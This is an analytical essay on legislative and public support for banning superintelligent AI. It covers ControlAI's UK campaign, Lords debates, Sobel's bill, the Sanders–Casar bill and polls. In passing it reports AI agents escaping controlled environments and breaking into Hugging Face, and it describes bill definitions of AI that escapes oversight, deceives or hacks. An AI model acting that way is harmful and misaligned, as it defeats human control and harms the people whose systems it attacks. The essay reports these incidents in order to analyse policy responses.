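The number of supporters passed 100 in the week of 11 December 2025, according to California Insider, and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Alex Sobel still gave the figure as "over 125" when he announced his plans for September. The published total had barely changed over the summer, perhaps because ControlAI had turned its attention to the bill.

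Ninety-three of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after that count, so some of the 32 may have lost their seats.

A copy of the online list from May contains 120 different names, 44 of them MPs. These MPs make up just under 7 percent of the 650-seat House of Commons. Even if all five missing supporters were MPs, the share would be 7.5 percent. The 44 include all four Green MPs and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024, as well as John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party and the Conservative Desmond Swayne.

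lgonza and the co-author give a higher share, about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. That implies a total of roughly 1,400, which is close to the size of the two Houses at Westminster. They seem to have counted the devolved signatories without counting the devolved legislatures. For Westminster alone, the share is between 6 and 7 percent.

Of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5 percent signed afterward. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May, which at that rate would have produced roughly 80 signatures, so about a third of the supporters probably signed by email or before anyone had briefed them. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website. These emails persuaded an estimated five to ten parliamentarians.

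ControlAI persuaded half of the politicians it met, which is a good result, especially as many had never heard of the danger. But that rate can't be applied to all of Parliament, because politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. If ControlAI did contact every MP, about 93 percent of those it contacted had not signed after a year and a half. Some must have refused, but others may never have seen the request, and ministers can't easily sign a statement that presses their own government to act.

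### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. Its 125 supporters in 16 months easily beat the roughly 45 a year won by Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to support a Climate and Nature Bill. However, these totals mix MPs with peers and, in ControlAI's case, with members of devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs makes its record look more ordinary.

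| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per year | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 45 | 16 months | About 34 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 | A particular climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 | A referendum on membership of the European Union |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | A motion in favour of a climate law |

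The annual rates are calculated from lgonza's figures, except that the ControlAI row uses the list of names.

ControlAI started from a harder position than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour launched, and 61 percent of the public wanted a referendum before the People's Pledge began asking for one. Few MPs had thought about superintelligence in 2024. The Big Ask is an encouraging precedent, because the government announced a climate bill only 18 months after the campaign began. But that campaign persuaded 64 percent of MPs to support it, and had the backing of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people who wrote letters.

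The assessment also rates ControlAI's request as demanding. I think this overstates how much ControlAI asks, since Zero Hour asks MPs to support a specific bill, while a Labour MP could sign ControlAI's statement just because they want the government to keep a promise.

### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first states that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. This accurately describes the 2023 extinction statement, and a politician could accept it while doubting that AI will kill anyone.

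In the second paragraph, signatories praise specialised AI for science and medicine, then claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". By endorsing the word "would" rather than "could", they accept that building superintelligence would be harmful, so ControlAI can fairly describe its supporters as recognising a threat to national security.

The request, in the third paragraph, is for the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise before winning the 2024 election. The text does not contain the words "ban" or "prohibit", and a law that required companies to submit their models for safety tests could satisfy the request without forbidding superintelligence.

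Signatories haven't asked for a ban by signing, though many may well favour one, since it would be odd to believe that superintelligence would compromise national security and still want someone to build it. Some may think that regulation would be enough to keep companies from building anything dangerous, or that a ban would fail.

ControlAI's published strategy is to make lawmakers aware of the danger first, and then to seek national laws and international agreements against developing superintelligence. In Canada, it has launched a campaign that calls directly for a prohibition, according to lgonza and the co-author. In the UK, it invites members of the public to ask their MPs for legislation prohibiting superintelligence, but on the page with its campaign statement it offers MPs a "surgical" bill to regulate frontier AI.

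The milder text was probably easier to sign, and it gave ControlAI a group of sympathetic politicians to approach later with a stronger one. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) had already argued that the government could fulfil its promise by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal.

### The House of Lords debates

Several peers called for a prohibition in January 2026. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the parliamentary record. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech.

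Six of the first eight speakers in the debate are on ControlAI's list of supporters, so their speeches help show what the signatures mean. Fairfax asked for a ban, and Lord Goldsmith asked for one "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". Baroness Cass agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said. The other three made different requests. Baroness Kidron was worried about Britain's dependence on American technology and wanted a stronger AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Baroness Foster asked for regulation with safeguards against harm, and Baroness Browning wanted to know the government's timetable.

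Goldsmith claimed that many of those in the room had already called for a prohibition. If he was thinking of ControlAI's statement, its text doesn't support that interpretation.

On 29 January, Labour's Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He too thanked ControlAI for its support. According to Parallel Parliament, he answered people who think such an agreement is impossible by saying that governments had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and that over 98 percent of the world's nations had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

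Hunt also cited Baroness Warnock's committee on human fertilisation, an example he took from another peer, Baroness Harding. The committee proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. This is a good example of setting a limit before anyone can reach it, but the rule also permitted research up to that limit, so it is as much a precedent for early regulation as for a ban. Hunt seemed to want both, since he called for a moratorium and for safeguards to ensure that development "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner".

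The Bishop of Hereford considered an international moratorium the only safe course until machines could have something like wisdom and love, and people could shut them down safely. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope". Strasburger isn't on ControlAI's list from May, so the list omits some supporters of a halt. It also includes people who may not want one.

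Other peers had doubts about a moratorium. The Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's government would probably obstruct it. She preferred to make companies report what they were doing and submit to audits. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), concluded after consulting colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted the government to consider compelling companies to open their models for safety testing. Labour's Lord Stevenson asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

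The UK could ban superintelligence domestically without Trump's permission, so Neville-Jones's objection does not apply to the first half of Fairfax's proposal. But such a ban would do little about companies that train their models in the United States. Peers do not vote at the end of this kind of debate, so there is no tally of support.

### The kill-switch amendment

On 18 March 2026, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. ControlAI advised on the drafting.

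The amendment would not have banned anything in advance. It addresses superintelligence by requiring the minister to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition of superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI thought this might become the first legal definition. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

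An MP can support a kill switch as a precaution while still wanting AI development to continue. The 11 co-sponsors are therefore better evidence of support for emergency powers than for a ban.

### What Sobel's bill would forbid

Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the Commons on 8 September. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI had announced the bill the day before. In his speech, quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

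ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by outcomes. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security by neutralising, getting around or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would therefore allow an AI that solved every open problem in mathematics but posed no such threat, while banning a much narrower system that could disable the country's defences.

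This avoids Dean Ball's objection that any definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want. But nobody can safely build a system to test whether it could defeat the army, so the bill also covers "precursors", meaning the resources, skills and research that could lead to superintelligence.

| Precursor | Examples in the bill | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers would record who uses it, how much and for what purpose. |
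| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, developing weapons and other dangerous technology | Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, and deliberately improving them would be a crime. |
| Accelerants | Automating AI research | Pursuing this goal would be a crime. |

The skills count only when a system can use them without meaningful human direction, but this part of the bill would still affect current work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were nowhere near able to overpower the British state, yet a company that deliberately trained such agents in the UK to become better hackers could be committing an offence. This is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's promise of a "surgical" bill, although a narrower bill might leave companies free to develop each dangerous ability separately.

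The rule on automated research would be easier to evade. It applies when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of research that no person has approved before each main stage. For the dangerous skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement explicitly doesn't count, but the rule on automated research has no such wording. A company might argue that it had complied because an employee approved whatever the AI proposed.

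Individuals who break the central ban could go to prison for life. Companies could pay £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would normally have to order the destruction of the models involved. Following a voluntary safety code or intending the research to be beneficial would not be a defence.

The bill includes no procedure for lifting the ban once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. In this respect, it is stricter than both the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and what Goldsmith requested in January. A later Parliament could repeal the law, but supporters of a conditional prohibition might want the conditions written into it.

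The offences cover only activities that take place at least substantially in the UK, so the home secretary would also have a duty to seek an international agreement that bans superintelligence everywhere and restricts its precursors. The agreement should include inspections and ways to induce other countries to join. The home secretary would have to convene a ministerial meeting at least once every six months and report to Parliament each year. Because the duty is only to seek an agreement, a government that negotiated in good faith and failed would still have obeyed the law.

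ControlAI's text still needs work. For example, the clause that penalises companies for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection. Bills at this early stage often have only a title and a summary in Parliament's records, as Parallel Parliament notes. A politician who supports Sobel's bill may therefore be endorsing its general aim rather than every offence in ControlAI's draft.

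### The letter to the prime minister

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians, 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Goldsmith signed despite his earlier preference for a conditional ban, and so did Foster, who in January had asked only for regulation.

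This letter gives the best available count of support for a ban at Westminster, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill. The campaign statement had more signatories, 93 members of the two Houses by May, so at least a dozen of them evidently did not sign the letter. They may have objected to the bill, or they may not have answered in time, since the letter came only three days after Sobel introduced it.

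The number of MPs is smaller still, because some signatories, including Butler, Goldsmith, Foster and Floella Benjamin, sit in the Lords. If every signatory had been an MP, they would have made up about 11 percent of the Commons. Peers can debate and amend bills, and some of those who signed have experience of government that most MPs lack, but their votes don't count towards a majority in the Commons.

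ControlAI also published the letter. Given the group's central role, the statement, the debates and the letter are largely results of one campaign, which returned to many of the same people with a stronger request, rather than independent signs of growing concern. Campaign groups often draft bills for backbenchers, who have small staffs, and a politician can sincerely support words that somebody else wrote. Fairfax, for instance, told the Lords that he had first spoken about such dangers in his twenties, long before ControlAI existed.

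### The second reading and the November debate

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely go further. Usually only ballot bills, whose sponsors win priority in a draw, get enough time for a proper debate. To progress, other private members' bills need either a high place on the day's agenda or no objection from any MP. The government does not support Sobel's bill, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures instead. Sobel wrote that his bill would nevertheless "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

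The second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs can debate and vote on its general principles, was due on Friday 13 November. It is unclear what happened that day, but a full debate is unlikely, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first on this subject in the Commons chamber.

Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who was to lead the November debate, had signed ControlAI's statement. He planned to ask the government to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence", regulate the most powerful systems and lead international talks through the G20. "Restrict" could include a ban, but these requests are closer to the campaign statement than to Sobel's bill. The debate was in backbench time, so MPs could use it to press ministers but not to change the law.

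lgonza and a co-author searched official disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, but only about one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job. ControlAI had also chosen to focus on backbenchers, whose support is easier to win but who have little control over the parliamentary timetable.

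Neither House is known to have held a recorded vote on prohibiting superintelligence. In such a vote, MPs who never answered ControlAI's emails would also have to decide whether to take a position.

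## Support in the US Congress and other legislatures

Members of the US Congress began writing bills about losing control of AI roughly a year before any of them introduced a ban on superintelligence. Some of those earlier bills had Republican sponsors, but no Republican is known to support the ban. A senator and a few House Democrats support it, and its prospects now depend on the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

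### What members backed before the ban

The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers to put their largest systems through a government testing programme before deploying them. CongressDocket gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the figure in the later Sanders–Casar bill. A developer that deployed such a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Testers would attack the models at least as hard as real hackers do, and officials would work out how to contain a dangerous model.

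The bill defines superintelligence but would not ban it. According to the text on Congress.wiki, officials would draft options, "including potential nationalization", for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Prevention might mean a ban, but the government might equally manage superintelligence by taking over a company and finishing the work itself. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, so a senator could vote for the bill without choosing between prevention and management. Quiver Quantitative, which tracks legislation, lists only two sponsors.

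The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act followed in July 2026. As its name suggests, it concerns emergencies and, like the British "kill switch" amendment, would not ban superintelligence.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, shares the main worry of the ban's supporters. In his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he focuses on what happens if AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than on AI as a tool in human hands. He wants the government to pay for research on preventing this, because he doesn't think technology companies have a financial reason to do it.

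Sanders first sought to limit data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced on 25 March 2026, would stop the construction of new ones until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill cites the Statement on Superintelligence among its reasons. However, companies could still pursue superintelligence in their existing data centres, and the moratorium would end once the new law passed, even if that law did not ban superintelligence.

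In early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track pending bills on AI oversight, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summer's incidents had worried some Republicans, but the ten members asked for oversight rather than a ban.

### Two dates and two definitions

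Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Several reports confuse the two dates. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) already described bills in both countries on 8 September. Sanders's office had called the bill "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

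The mistake matters because the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of superintelligence in between. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, they described it as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

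Both versions have an alternative test, which covers a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The first version would have banned artificial general intelligence, since a system that matches people across all domains also matches them across a broad range, and it might have covered some existing models. The second version is narrower but still sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. "Human cognitive performance" could refer to an average person or to the best specialist in each field, and "most domains" depends on how human knowledge is divided. If the comparison is with an average person, a prosecutor could argue that a company is close to crossing the line or already has.

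Someone who read about the ban in early September and someone who read about it in October may therefore have approved of different things.

### How the bill would work

The bill contains several rules with different scopes, and the ban in its title is only one of them.

| Rule | Systems covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Those that exceed human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody may develop or deploy them |
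| Ban on precursors | Any system with one of six listed traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy them, even inside a company |
| Pause | Those trained on 10²⁵ operations or more | Development stops until a new department is fully staffed and has set rules |
| Approval | The same large systems, after the pause | Companies need a charter, and the department must approve each system before deployment |

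The bill calls the traits in the second row "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the ability to automate AI research, hack into computers, deceive people and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system's ability to modify its own functions also counts, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The pause would begin at once. DeepSeek-R1 falls below the threshold, so a developer could still train another model of that size unless it had one of the forbidden traits. The end of the pause would depend on Congress and the president as much as on safety, because they would have to fund the department, confirm its head and hire its staff. An administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one that liked AI could appoint people who would write lenient rules.

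Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The company would also have to submit its plans before developing a system. According to Tom's Guide, the department, advised by a board of scientists, could order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, modify it or disable it. This resembles the licensing regime that Max Tegmark defended in his debate with Dean Ball, but adds a permanent ban.

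Company decision-makers, and individuals outside a company, who recklessly violate the law would face up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors would not need to prove that they intended to build anything forbidden. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) attributes the comparison between these penalties and those for illegal nuclear weapons work to press coverage, but the sponsors make it themselves in their press release.

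The United States would have to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, though, as in Alex Sobel's British bill, it would not have to secure them. It would also have to coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The new department would share this work with the State Department. The domestic ban would apply whether or not China agreed to one, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause for that reason. Sanders answered this objection in the Los Angeles Times by pointing out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That precedent supports an agreement more than it supports acting first, because Reagan did not give up American missiles before the treaty was signed.

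### Whether the bill would ban today's AI

Del Schlangen argues in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) that the precursor rule would outlaw models that companies already use. He points to the first listed trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said models can get around restrictions and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Schlangen concludes that if the sponsors are right about these models, their bill would make the models illegal.

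In the same press release, Casar described this trait more narrowly, as developing new AI "instead of humans". A court might accept that "automate" means taking over the whole process, since otherwise a short program that cleans training data would qualify. On that reading, a model that writes code for a human researcher would be legal.

But the word "or" weakens this defence. A model can greatly accelerate research while people remain in charge, and there is some evidence that this is happening. Schlangen cites a November assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling is "great", but a company would take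 a serious risk by assuming that it isn't.

Other traits may be even easier to find. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a prohibition on systems able to deceive people could cover nearly all chatbots unless courts read it to mean deception by a system for its own ends. The prohibition also covers possession, not only development. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website probably doesn't possess the model, but a university that has downloaded one to its own computers does.

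Schlangen's objection therefore succeeds against the precursor rule. It is much weaker against the ban on superintelligence, which has its own definition. A legislator could delete or rewrite the list of traits and still keep that ban.

He also complains that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. This is awkward for Casar, who told reporters it was critical that the bill targeted this process, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill targets it mainly through the trait about automating research. A definition would help developers know what they could do, although it might also help them design a process that fell just outside it.

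Schlangen's broader complaint is that the bill punishes what a system could do rather than harm it has done. This complaint is weaker, because laws on explosives also forbid possession before any harm occurs. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence might kill everyone can't sensibly want prosecutors to wait for the harm.

The sponsors have a partial reply. Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about AI's potential in medicine. But he did not claim that the bill would spare every current model. He said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, and according to the press release, the new department would supervise their removal. This suggests that he expects companies to remove those capabilities from existing systems and keep using the systems. Sanders's office gave the summer's break-ins as a reason for the bill, and those also involved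 current models, so a bill that exempted such models would not fully serve its stated purpose.

Developers probably could not comply, because the skill a model uses to find a weakness in its owner's software is much the same skill it would use to break into somebody else's. A company might have to make a model worse at programming to make it legal. The British bill is slightly less strict because it targets the improvement of dangerous skills, whereas the American bill would forbid having a system with those skills.

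### Who supports the bill in Congress

Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, introduced the Senate version as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version as H.R. 10538. Both bills were still in committee in November. Roll Call and the Associated Press named no other cosponsors when they reported the introduction. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and so has influence over a large group of House Democrats, but his sponsorship doesn't commit them to the bill.

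Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a ban on superintelligence after the elections. The positions of other members of Congress who have acted on the issue vary considerably.

| Member | Party and chamber | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Independent, Senate | A permanent ban, a pause and a new department |
| Greg Casar | Democrat, House | The same, and later a separate bill on recursive self-improvement |
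| Yassamin Ansari | Democrat, House | A permanent ban, a pause and federal regulation |
| Ro Khanna | Democrat, House | An agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards |
| Brad Sherman | Democrat, House | Government research on AI with its own objectives |
| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat, Senate | Testing before deployment |
| Josh Hawley | Republican, Senate | Testing before deployment |

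Khanna's request, made on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, called for urgent action but did not mention a ban. Two Democratic governors whom the Associated Press discusses alongside possible presidential candidates also chose regulation that month. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. So far, only part of the party's progressive wing supports a ban.

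The bill's supporters outside Congress include several employees of AI companies, but not every group that campaigns on the dangers of AI supports it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had argued for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping to end reckless competition. Cautious members of Congress have little reason to endorse the bill if an organisation with those views won't.

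A low number of sponsors is weaker evidence of opposition than it would be for an older bill. Congress had little time to consider this one before the November elections, and members in close races may have avoided a bill that opponents could describe as sending programmers to prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggested that even if the effort failed, it showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. He wanted candidates to test that, saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

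### What the midterms changed

Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Sanders and Casar had said their bill should be a top priority if this happened. Ansari responded to the result on X, demanding a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a permanent ban on superintelligence. These demands match the three main parts of the bill.

Landes rightly points out that regulation, a pause and a ban are separate requests. The pause would end when the department was ready, but only another act of Congress could lift the ban. A Democratic majority might agree to regulate AI but reject the pause and the ban.

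The result helps the bill mainly because, from January, Democrats will chair the committees that decide which bills get hearings and votes. They can call company executives to testify and bring a ban, or part of one, before members who have never had to take a position on it. Under Republican control, the bill faced what the Associated Press called "long odds".

The legislation is still unlikely to become law. S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and gather cosponsors again. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so these would need some Republican support. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", could also veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

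The election was also not a vote on superintelligence. The clearest AI-related results came from local ballots on data centres. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 such measures, about 33 of which were restrictive and passed. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Someone who opposes a data centre nearby may not object to one in another state, regardless of what the company trains there.

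Casar appears to think a narrow bill could pass. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. He wanted to stop the process from continuing unabated until people had better control of the situation.

Such a bill could be easier to support than the September one. It might not create a new department or include a list of traits, and Casar's "until" suggests a conditional prohibition, which would be closer to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence than his permanent ban is. It could also be more urgent, since companies are already automating their research and nobody has built a superintelligence. But it would ban only one route to superintelligence, so a developer that got there with human researchers in charge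 throughout would not have broken it. When the interviewer asked how a ban on self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, whose wording on automated research is the part critics find easiest to attack.

### Whether Republican concern has become support

No Republican member of Congress is known to support the Sanders–Casar bill or to have introduced a different ban. Hawley has gone furthest, with a bill that would require officials to prepare options for preventing superintelligence. He could call for a ban without contradicting himself, but he would have to explain why the government should impose one before completing the tests he proposed.

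Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has circulated a draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines terms including catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and independent organisations that verify what developers do. People who write about an acceptable level of mitigation usually expect the activity to go ahead. The draft is evidence that a Republican can take catastrophe seriously in legislation, but it would regulate AI development rather than ban superintelligence.

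Republicans outside Congress have been bolder. Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement, and the Associated Press reports that Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Republicans including Bannon. Axios notes that the two men had already united in opposing data centres. However, Bannon has no vote in Congress, and he may be freer to disagree with Trump than a senator who needs the president's endorsement.

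The gap between concern and support has several possible causes. Republicans who dislike large technology companies may dislike the new cabinet department required by the bill even more. Many of them also accept Trump's argument that the United States is in a race with China, which a domestic ban would give up. Sanders's name on the bill probably deters some of them too. A narrower bill without the department and with a Republican sponsor would remove two of these obstacles, so the response to Casar's proposal in 2027 should show how much of the reluctance was about superintelligence.

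### Canada, Germany and the European Parliament

Elsewhere, support for a prohibition has mostly not gone beyond hearings and signatures. No bill to prohibit superintelligence is known to have come before the Canadian parliament, the German Bundestag or the European Parliament.

In Canada, Yoshua Bengio testified to a House of Commons committee in March 2026, so some members have heard the argument. This doesn't show that they support it, because committees hear many witnesses they disagree with. ControlAI's Canadian campaign may eventually provide a better measure. Unlike the group's British statement, it asks directly for a prohibition, so even a short list of Canadian politicians who back it would be good evidence of support for a ban.

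Three of the European Parliament's 720 members were among the early signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, and they signed as individuals. Parliament can't introduce EU legislation by itself. A majority of its members could ask the European Commission to propose a ban, but the Commission could decline.

The EU's AI Act already uses the same threshold as the Sanders–Casar pause, 10²⁵ operations in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk, but the developer may continue to build larger models. European legislators have banned certain AI practices they consider unacceptable, such as some forms of social scoring, but they have not banned AI above a given level of capability.

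German supporters of a ban would have to work within the same law, which applies directly in every EU member state. The Bundestag could still call for a European or international prohibition, and such a vote would matter more than a few signatures in Brussels because of Germany's influence in the EU.

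## What opinion polls find about a ban

Pollsters have been asking the public about prohibiting superintelligence since 2023. In the seven polls below, between 58 and 69 percent of respondents took the more restrictive side. The polls are good evidence that most people want developers to hold back, but weaker evidence of support for a law, because some of the questions don't mention one.

A few organisations ran or commissioned all seven polls. YouGov polled Americans for the AI Policy Institute in 2023 and Britons for ControlAI in 2025. The Sentience Institute, which tracks American views on AI, asked about a ban in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Future of Life Institute sponsored two polls, including one by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. Bryson Gillette ran another poll in September 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm,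 asked about the Sanders–Casar proposal.

| Field dates | Sample | Sponsor and pollster | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US adults, nationally representative | Sentience Institute | Do you support a ban on developing artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans? | 63% support |
| 2–6 September 2023 | 1,118 US voters, online | AI Policy Institute; YouGov | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligent AI? | 63% yes |
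| 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults, online | ControlAI; YouGov | Do you support prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans? | 60% support |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults, by text message and online panel | Future of Life Institute; Bryson Gillette | How, if at all, should companies develop superhuman AI? | 30% never; 34% only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe; 16% in between; 11% through normal business processes; 5% as quickly as possible; 4% other or unsure |
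| 19–20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters, web panels | Future of Life Institute | Should superintelligence be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, with strong public support? | 45% strongly agree; 24% somewhat agree; 24% not sure; 7% somewhat disagree; 2% strongly disagree |
| Published 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Data for Progress | Do you support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support; 25% oppose; about 7% neither |
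| End of September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Bryson Gillette | Do you oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |

The 11 and 4 percent in the 2025 row come from subtraction. The February 2026 answers add up to 102 percent, presumably because of rounding.

### The polls of 2023

A much-repeated figure comes from a poll by the AI Policy Institute. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, and calls the jury "unanimous", although 63 percent is not unanimous. The same article says the poll asked whether regulation should have the goal of "delaying" such AI. Delaying is a weaker aim than preventing, so the 63 percent may include people who only wanted more time.

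Other answers in the poll suggest voters did not distinguish sharply between strict and mild measures. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 67 percent wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can be, within a few points of the share who wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether. The margin of error was 3.2 points.

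The AIMS survey also found that 63 percent of respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, 64 percent a worldwide ban on data centres large enough to train it, and 69 percent a six-month pause. Bans on other technologies had more support, with about 70 percent in favour of a global ban on sentient AI, 71 percent a ban on humans enhanced with AI, and 72 percent a ban on robot-human hybrids.

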